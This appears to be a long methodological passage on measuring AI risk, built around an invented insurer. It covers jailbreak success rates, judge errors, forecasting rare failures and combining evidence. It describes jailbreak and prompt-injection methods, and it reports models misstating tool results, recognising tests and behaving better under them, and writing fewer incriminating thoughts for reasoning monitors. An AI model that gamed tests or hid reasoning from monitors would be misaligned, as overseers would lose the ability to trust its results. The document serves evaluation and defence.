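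Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. Another study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave the baseline, the unmodified request, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries as well, at a high temperature on Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 isn't reliable, but much of the methods' apparent success could have come from the extra tries.

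Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found something similar at an ordinary temperature. They tested Llama 2 on 50 unmodified requests, and a language-model judge counted no successes with one response per request but counted successes for half of the requests with 100 responses each. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates don't apply to current models, but comparisons of attack success rates still need an equal number of tries.

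They also changed the number of tries allowed to two attacks. One hides the request in a fictional story and originally had one try. The other repeatedly rewords the request and had up to 25. Under those limits, the rewording attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the story attack. When each could produce at most five responses, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. The second test also restricted the rewording attack to one line of search instead of five, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

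The insurer can measure the same kind of baseline by submitting each false claim 20 times without any trick. If the assistant pays a plain false claim 8 times in 20 and pays it 12 times in 20 with a doctored invoice, the invoice raises the success rate only from 40% to 60%. Fixing how the assistant checks claims would then be more urgent than defending against doctored invoices.

### Errors by the judge

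The formula for a detector's expected flag rate also applies to a judge. With one attempt per goal, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported rate}] = s_J\,\alpha + f_J\,(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, $s_J$ the judge's sensitivity and $f_J$ its false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives will report 5.9% on average. Most of the reported successes would be mistakes.

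A judge can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 0.5 for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. It follows that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem.

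Such differences occur in practice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, compares the automatic judge with 600 human labels. The judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11% in hacking. If the true success rate were 20% in both subjects, these misses would lower the measured rate by nearly 7 percentage points in biology and about 2 in hacking. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a study in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. With one judge, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while with another it was 64% and 36%.

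Some judges measure the wrong thing. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues used it on attacks that translate a request into a less common language and then translate the answer back. Keyword matching gave these attacks a 96% success rate, the highest of eight methods. A language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing gave them 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the responses, and 31 were just the request translated back into English. Disagreement between two judges doesn't normally show which one is wrong, but here reading the responses mostly does.

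False positives matter more with repeated attempts, because one is enough to mark the whole goal as achieved. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors will wrongly count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 failed attempts at each. A team that reports the best of many attempts therefore has to validate the judge on whole goals, using all the responses to each, as well as on single responses.

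The validation sample also has to resemble the test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a set that people had labelled. If that rate held for the whole benchmark, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks. The labelled responses came from just 15 original prompts and must have been harder to judge than the rest, or different in some other way. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the judge's error rates from this set, would give a negative attack success rate, which is impossible.

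The insurer can avoid most of these problems because the test ledger shows which refund attempts succeeded, and people can read every response to the 200 disclosure attempts.

### Test prompts that break no rule

A rate can be wrong even with a perfect judge if the goals aren't harmful. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used ten prompts for each category of forbidden use, and reported its highest success rate, over 0.80 on two models, for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the wording of OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could help with something, so a model that only said yes could count as jailbroken.

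A high success rate for unmodified requests is a warning sign that the prompts may not be harmful. In some categories of that study the rate was between 0.80 and 0.94, and one of the "harmful" prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The models may have been unsafe, but it's more likely that many prompts were harmless.

The insurer could make the same mistake with a goal such as "get a refund for a cancelled policy" if some customers who cancel are entitled to one. Before the exercise, a claims handler should confirm that achieving each goal would break a written rule.

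Attack success rates are also hard to compare between kinds of harm, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. If the assistant fails on three refund goals and no disclosure goals, it may protect personal details better than it handles refunds, or the testers may have written disclosure goals that were harder to achieve.

### Margins of error when attempts share a goal

All 36 successes in the insurer's 600 attempts came from three goals. If the testers had chosen other goals in place of those three, they might have seen no successes. The usual margin of error, 1.9 percentage points around the 6% success rate, doesn't account for this because the formula treats the attempts as independent.

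*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report on benchmarks, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. The same distinction applies to attacks and determines what the insurer's margin should be. If the insurer wants to know only how the assistant would do on the same 30 goals again, the uncertainty comes from variation between repeated attempts, and the margin is about 1.2 points. If it wants to know about similar goals in general, it also has to allow for its choice of goals.

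*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates these sources by writing each question's score as its own average plus a random component. With $n$ goals and $m$ attempts at each, the standard error for similar goals in general is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success probability between goals and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between attempts at the same goal. In the insurer's results, these are about 0.032 and 0.024. The standard error is 3.3 points and the margin 6.6, more than three times what the usual formula gives. For this purpose the 600 attempts are worth about as much as 50 independent ones.

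The formula also helps with planning. Doubling the attempts to 40 per goal would reduce the margin only from 6.6 to 6.5 points. Spreading the same 600 attempts over 60 goals, with ten each, would reduce the margin to about 4.7 points.

A margin of 6.6 points around 6% extends below zero, a sign that the method doesn't suit so few goals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against standard large-sample intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the insurer has 30 for this purpose. It can instead report the share of goals achieved, 10%, with an interval designed for small counts, which runs from about 3.5% to 26%.

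Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the system's overall ability. In their tests on 22 language models, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. NIST notes that they need more assumptions, though analysts can check some of them. Because attacks never succeeded on 27 of the 30 goals, the insurer has too little information to estimate difficulties well, and the simpler interval is easier to defend.

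An attack success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

### Before-and-after tests of one system

These problems might seem to make success rates useless, but many of them matter less when an organisation tests one system before and after a change, with the same goals, attempts and judge. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the expected difference between two single-attempt rates is

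$$(s_J - f_J)(\alpha_{\text{before}} - \alpha_{\text{after}}).$$

With any judge better than guessing, the difference between two reported rates has the right sign on average but is too small. Ratios are less reliable. If the true rate halves from 2% to 1%, the rate reported by a judge with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives will fall by only about an eighth, from 6.7% to 5.9%.

Using the same goals twice also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the insurer later tries 100 goals ten times each, and the testers achieve 20 before a repair and 12 after it. If these were two separate samples of goals, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. But the goals were the same, and the testers achieved ten of them only before the repair and two only after it. If the repair had no effect, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, so the improvement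 is probably real. According to the summary *A Statistical Approach to LLM Evaluation*, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends analysing such paired differences.

Maple and colleagues built the MLCommons benchmark around pairs of this kind. They gave eight models 264 prompts, first unmodified and then with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier release of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating the decrease as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

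A fixed test stops being fair when the people building the defence know what is in it. Suppose the insurer's engineers have the list of attacks on those 100 goals and adjust the filter until only one still works, which lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 1%. Another team then writes new attacks of the same kinds, and they succeed on 18 of 100 goals. The test procedure stayed the same, but after the tuning it mainly measured whether the filter recognised the listed attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the same warning about benchmarks whose questions end up in a model's training data. MLCommons keeps its attacks and the details of its judge private for this reason. The insurer should protect its goals and attacks in the same way as its planted test attacks.

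Changing the model can also alter the judge's errors, as in the example of the grounding detector after an upgrade. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network on AI measurement, says to use the same scoring criteria and graders for any results being compared, and to validate automatic scoring against human judgments. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, but this advice suits it.

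An assistant can also improve its score by refusing more requests. In the MLCommons results, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have failed to decode the answers. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak might also turn away genuine customers. The insurer should therefore run a set of honest claims through both versions and report how many each wrongly refuses.

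### A reporting checklist

Readers usually can't correct a badly defined rate afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the results. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST also asks evaluators to state their uncertainty and qualify their claims in its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations.

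| What to report | The invented insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Test ledger shows payment of a false claim, or a reply discloses another customer's details |
| Goals | 30, ten per harm; a claims handler confirmed that each would break a written rule |
| Attacker and target | Customer who sees only replies; complete assistant, with versions and settings |
| Attempts | 20 fresh conversations per goal; no early stopping |
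| Result for attempts | 36 of 600 succeeded (6%) |
| Result for goals | 3 of 30 achieved within 20 attempts (10%) |
| Results by harm | 3 of 20 refund goals; 0 of 10 disclosure goals |
| Baseline | Same goals without any trick, 20 attempts each: 0 of 600 succeeded |
| Judge | Ledger for refunds; two people read all 200 disclosure attempts |
| Uncertainty | 6% of attempts, plus or minus 1.2 points, for these 30 goals; 3.5% to 26% of similar goals within 20 attempts |
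| Honest claims | 4 of 200 wrongly refused |
| Prior exposure | The filter's engineers had not seen the goals or attacks |
| Records | Every prompt, response and verdict, stored by goal and attempt |

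## Predicting behaviour in use and checking the prediction

A failure rate from a test measures how often the system failed in that test, so the hypothetical insurer has to use it to forecast how often customers will encounter failures. It can check the forecast against its logs after release.

A good test result can be misleading simply because a system handles far more conversations in use than in testing. An error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but an 86% chance of appearing at least once in a month of 200,000. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 conversations that finds no errors is still consistent with up to 600 errors a month.

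### Extrapolating from near misses

Even a test without failures contains useful information, because some questions come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. Their method has five steps:

1. *Draw test questions* from the same population as the questions the system will receive in use.
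2. *Estimate each question's elicitation probability*, $p$, which is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to generate hundreds of answers to the question and count. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the model's own word probabilities give $p$ directly.
3. *Convert each probability to a score*, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and rank the questions.
4. *Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.* If $S(\psi)$ is the share of questions that score above $\psi$, the line is $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$.
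5. *Extend the line* to $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions expected in use. This gives the score, and therefore the probability, of the riskiest question among $n$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that insurers use to estimate how high the worst flood in a century will be.

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its assistant will promise flood cover that a policy excludes. It tests 1,000 questions. The riskiest draws the false promise 1% of the time and the tenth-riskiest 0.1% of the time, with the others on a straight line between them. The value of $-\ln p$ is 6.9 for the tenth-riskiest question and 4.6 for the riskiest, so it falls by a third when questions become ten times rarer. If that continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will draw the false promise about 5% of the time, and the riskiest of 200,000 about 16% of the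 time.

The overall risk depends on more than the riskiest question. If each of 200,000 questions had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the error, no single question would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one error would be 86%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this aggregate risk by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

They tested the method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. With a margin as wide as a factor of ten, the insurer's 16% could be 2%, so the forecast is better for deciding what to investigate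 than for estimating losses.

The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same population, that attackers don't adapt, that the line stays straight, and that the test includes the kinds of questions that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the simulated deployment was only eight times the size of the test.

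One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. Suppose the insurer's assistant is bad at questions about houseboats, which come up in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, while a month of real use has about 20. Fitting the line more carefully won't help, because the line describes only questions about cars and houses. The insurer would have to deliberately include houseboat questions in the test and make a separate forecast for them.

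Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three, but a company that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to fine-tune it.

Another approach is importance sampling, which tests an altered model that fails more often and then weights the count to correct for this, much as Pinterest does when it oversamples risky content. The main danger, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the altered model may hardly ever produce some kinds of failure that the real one does. The estimate then becomes erratic or collapses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines importance sampling with extrapolation and reports reliable forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries. All 7,725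 queries in that test were paraphrases of 309 originals, so they were probably less varied than real traffic.

With any of these methods, the analyst should decide in advance how many of the highest scores to use. Trying several cut-offs until one gives an interesting result is "threshold-fishing", which *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) identifies as one of three errors that would each have produced a publishable false finding.

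### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can test a new model on requests that users have already made, rather than guess what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, building on production evaluations it published in December 2025. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is its forecast rate. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

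The study covers four models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
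| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. Its largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service.

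OpenAI's older tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly in categories where behaviour had changed, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11. The insurer should likewise compare its forecast with simply reusing last month's figure, because a forecast that is no more accurate than that isn't worth much effort.

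The researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4's release and finalised the forecasts before looking at the real results. They later corrected two errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with. These steps are on record because the researchers had publicly registered their predictions and scoring rule.

The forecast and observed rates can also match when both are wrong. If the grader used for both misses half of all invented facts, both rates will be about half the true value, so the grader still needs to be checked against human labels.

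The insurer could use this method with the random sample of 2,000 conversations it keeps each month. If the new model gives unsupported answers in 80 of them, the forecast is 4.0%, with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. The insurer would also need to keep the attachments. OpenAI's study excluded conversations with files, but doing so here would remove every doctored invoice.

The replay needs a simulated refund tool so that it doesn't pay anyone. OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem with about 120,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, in which the model reads files and runs commands. It had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no additional information, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator was given the original conversation, the code as it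 was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. This is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, but the result may not hold for other companies' models.

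OpenAI has since used the method for later releases, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. Both figures come from simulations, so a flaw that affects both equally cancels out in the comparison. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, which shows how closely the simulation imitates the service but not how well it predicts a new model. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. The insurer can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old procedure until it has checked the forecast.

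Replays can't reveal failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't show up in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what customers will do with a new feature.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor forecast if recognising the test changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the insurer's assistant recognises 40% of test conversations as tests and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the others. The test will show a 3% violation rate, while the rate for customers, whose conversations don't look like tests, will be 5%. If the assistant recognised every test conversation, the test would show no violations.

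Researchers measure whether a model recognises tests in several ways. They can ask it whether a transcript comes from a test, as in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which uses 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. They can also search its written reasoning for mentions of being tested, or look for a difference between test and real prompts in its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could partly separate the two kinds of prompt using activations in all six open models studied. These methods measure different things. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never consider the question during its work, or it may consider the question without writing it down. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore cautions that silence about being in a test isn't evidence that a model is unaware of it.

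Williams and colleagues applied both transcript classification and reasoning searches to GPT-5.2:

| | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that a detector classified as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning that mentioned being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures, so realistic traffic seems to remove most of the problem for this model. The detector often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

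Some clues are harder to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test by its environment and recognising it by the task. A customer named "Test User 1" is a fault in the environment that the insurer can fix. A request to send £5,000 to a stranger may look like a test even if the customer's name is realistic, because few real customers would ask for it.

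The newest models still recognise many tests as tests. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, which makes one of Astra's best results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a planted target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have noticed the trap more often. Apollo's figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show how much recognition contributed to Astra's result.

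OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where recognition should matter less, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better. However, the flags came from reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, so some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that no longer shows in the reasoning. A judge that labelled the same tasks from the models' actions alone would help to separate the two explanations.

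The insurer can check whether the assistant behaves better when told it is being tested. It gives the assistant the same 500 requests twice, once as ordinary customer messages and once with an added line saying the conversation is a test. If the assistant breaks more rules in the ordinary version, the insurer shouldn't base a forecast on any test the assistant can recognise. If it breaks rules equally often in both versions, recognising a test probably matters little for those requests.

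### When the forecast and the logs disagree

Before release, the insurer should write down the forecast, its margin, the judge's instructions and the period over which it will check the result. Williams and colleagues used the third week after release and the week before it, which left time for the launch to settle. They found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. A single bad week is therefore weak evidence against a forecast.

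Suppose the insurer forecast that 4.0% of the new model's answers would be unsupported, and reviewers then find 120 such answers in a random 2,000 from real use, or 6.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 times. The insurer first confirms that the logs cover the same kinds of conversation as the replay, and then checks four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Invented result |
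|---|---|---|
| Error by the detector or reviewers | The same people relabel both sets of answers, mixed together and without dates | Still 4.0% and 6.0% |
| Real change in the model's behaviour since the test | Replay the old conversations with the model now in use | 4.1%, against 4.0% before release |
| Different users or questions | Replay the new conversations in the test environment | 5.7%, against 4.1% for the old ones |
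| Different system settings | Compare those replays with the real answers to the same conversations | 5.7% in the replay, 6.0% in real use |

Most of the gap appears when the questions change, so customers are probably asking harder questions than before. The differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points are small enough to be due to chance. Replacing the model would probably waste money, but the insurer can look at which subjects have become more common and improve the documents on them.

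Other results would have called for different fixes. If the rate in the replay of the old conversations had risen to 6%, the supplier might have updated the model without announcing it, and the insurer should ask whether it had. If the real answers had been much worse than replays of the same conversations, the cause could be a different system prompt, an outdated document store or a tool that fails under load. The model might also have recognised the replay as a test, so the insurer should check for anything in the replay that could reveal this before blaming the settings.

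Williams and colleagues used similar comparisons to find the source of their errors. They replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference from real use had to come from the test environment. They then compared the results with replays of the previous model's conversations to measure the effect of changing the users' questions. Because the two errors were sometimes in opposite directions and partly cancelled, a forecast can be right by luck. The insurer should therefore run these checks occasionally even when the forecast matches real use.

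Successful forecasting can also make later forecasts harder to check. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers companies that compare each new version with the old one on live customers, then stop doing so for versions that score well in tests. These companies no longer learn whether a good score still leads to a good outcome. The remedy is to still run the live comparison on a random selection of approved versions. The insurer could do this for one in five approved updates, leaving half its customers on the old version for two weeks and having reviewers label a random sample of answers from each half.

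## Assembling the evidence and deciding on it

Someone at the invented insurer has to decide whether the assistant may go on paying refunds. That takes three kinds of number: how often attackers try, how often they succeed and what a success costs. The simplest way to combine the first two is to multiply them. The planted test attacks suggested about 200 injection attempts a month. Suppose an earlier red-team exercise on the version now in use put the success rate at 2% of attempts. Then

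$$200 \times 0.02 = 4,$$

so the insurer should expect four successful attacks a month. Last month the assistant followed an attacker's instructions three times. That fits the estimate, since an average of four would produce three or fewer in about 43% of months.

### When multiplying works

The product is an average over many similar months. It doesn't require the attempts to be independent, but 2% has to be the average success rate of the attempts that real attackers make, and an average can hide a great deal. Suppose 180 of the 200 attempts are hopeless. The other 20 come from one fraudster, whose goal succeeds 20% of the time. The expected number of successes is still four, because $20 \times 0.2 = 4$. But anyone who applied the 2% average to this fraudster would calculate a 33% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, when the real chance is

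$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%.$$

Before multiplying, the insurer should check five conditions:

- *The attempts are alike.* The tested attempts need the same mix of goals and skill as the real ones. Specialists who try harder than ordinary fraudsters will produce too high a rate.
- *The units match.* A count of attempts goes with a success rate per attempt, not with the share of goals that testers achieved within 20 tries.
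- *Both numbers refer to the same point in the system.* The filter stopped 150 of last month's 200 attempts, and three of the remaining 50 succeeded, or 6%. Multiplying that 6% by all 200 attempts would give 12 successes instead of three.
- *Success doesn't change the number of attempts.* A fraudster who finds an invoice that works may send it a hundred more times or sell it to others.
- *The decision depends on an average.* If the insurer wants to know how bad a month could be, it needs the spread as well. With an average of four independent successes, about 96% of months would have between one and eight.

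### Adding the cost of each harm

Harms differ in cost, so the insurer should multiply separately for each one and then add:

$$\text{expected monthly loss} = \sum_h n_h\, p_h\, c_h,$$

where $n_h$ is the number of attempts at harm $h$, $p_h$ their success rate and $c_h$ the average cost of a success.

Suppose 180 of the month's attempts seek refunds and 20 seek another customer's details. If all four expected successes are refunds of £18, they cost £72 a month. The red team made 200 attempts to obtain personal details and never succeeded, so by the rule of three the success rate could still be 1.5%, or 0.3 disclosures a month. If each disclosure costs £50,000 in investigation and compensation, the expected loss is between zero and £15,000 a month. The true upper limit is higher, because the 200 attempts covered only ten goals.

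Almost everything the insurer knows is about the £72. Another hundred tests of refund fraud would make that figure more precise but wouldn't change the decision, while testing new disclosure goals could.

### How NIST combined three kinds of test

NIST's ARIA pilot is a worked example of combining evidence from different sources. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, and annotators labelled 508 dialogues from fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. To produce its 0-to-10 risk scores, NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' questionnaire answers in a tree. Individual answers are the leaves, each branch summarises the answers below it, and the overall score is at the root. NIST published three examples:

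| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the root is meant to take the highest of the three. The branches below it take means, or in some field-testing cases medians.

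The choice between mean and median can change both the overall score and which kind of testing it comes from. Field testers' answers about the TV guide produced five scores: 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. Their median is 5.00 and their mean is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46, and the overall score would have been 3.55, from red teaming instead of field testing.

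The meal planner's 6.30 is also an average of five very different scores, from 4.24 for out-of-date information to 9.00 for basic functionality, and Greenberg and colleagues caution that the high scores come from small samples. The fixed prompts for this task were eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between this score and the users' milder view: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and the overall score doesn't show which ones are correct.

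Taking the maximum also biases the overall score upward. If three kinds of test each have a true score of 4 and a standard error of 1, the highest of the three measured scores will average about 4.8. Adding a fourth kind of test can raise the overall score but never lower it, so a company that tests more thoroughly will tend to look riskier.

Each column is a different application doing a different task, so NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful. The table doesn't show that the travel planner is safer than the meal planner. The scores also have no margins of error yet, so Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe applications, not to rank them. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* adds that the programme is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. An insurer could borrow the tree, which lets a reader trace a summary back to its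 data, but it couldn't present an ARIA-style score as a certificate. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations.

### One entry for each claim

A decision-maker needs to see which claim each number supports. The insurer can keep a file with one entry per claim, as in this invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Undeserved refunds cost less than £1,000 a month |
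| Estimand | Total value of the refunds that the assistant paid in November to customers who were not entitled to them |
| Method | Two claims handlers checked a random 200 of the 1,900 refunds in the payment ledger |
| System version | Model, system prompt, filter and document store as of 1 November; no changes during the month |
| Result | 6 of 200 undeserved (3.0%; 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%); at £15 each, about £860 a month (£390 to £1,820) |
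| Known gaps | Leaves out refunds that employees approved on the assistant's advice; handlers may not recognise a good forgery |
| Assessor | Claims audit team, which did not build the assistant and doesn't report to those who did |
| Expiry | 28 February, or the first retest trigger |

The claim and the estimand need separate fields because they rarely match exactly. Here the claim is about months in general but the estimand is about November, so anyone who relies on the entry in January is assuming that January resembles November.

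The file should also include results that count against the system, such as the 36 successful attacks that delayed the next version. If staff file only the results that support a claim, a reader will see the successes without knowing how many tests were run.

### Setting thresholds before seeing results

The estimate of £860 is below the insurer's tolerance of £1,000, and the upper end of the interval is well above it. A manager who wants to keep automatic refunds could quote the first figure and one who wants to end them the second, and both would be quoting the entry correctly. The insurer can prevent this argument by writing down in October what it will do:

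| November's result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval is below £1,000 | Automatic refunds continue |
| Estimate is below £1,000 but the upper end is above it | The refund limit falls from £20 to £10 until a later result meets the first condition |
| Estimate is above £1,000 | Employees approve every refund |

November's result falls in the middle row. The handlers would have to check about 1,300 of the 1,900 refunds to bring the upper end below £1,000 if the rate stayed at 3%. The lower limit would probably take less work.

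It is worth working out how often a rule will give the wrong decision before adopting it. The insurer had planned to delay a release if more than three of 600 attempts produced an undeserved payment. If attempts succeed independently, a version with a true success rate of 0.2% will fail this test about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% will pass about 15% of the time. Successes tend to cluster on a few goals, which makes both errors more likely. If a 15% chance of releasing the weaker version is too high, the insurer has to lower the threshold or test more goals.

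Some failures need their own threshold, separate from the averages. A month of good results on refunds shouldn't offset the disclosure of a customer's medical claim, so the insurer might suspend the assistant's access to customer records after a single confirmed disclosure.

### When the sources disagree

Results that seem to conflict often measure different things. Suppose the red team gets refunds from the assistant with doctored invoices, but handlers find no doctored invoices behind the refunds in the ledger. Both results can be right, because real fraudsters may not have tried this yet. The red-team result should guide the limit on how much the assistant can pay out unsupervised, and the ledger should guide the budget for this month's losses.

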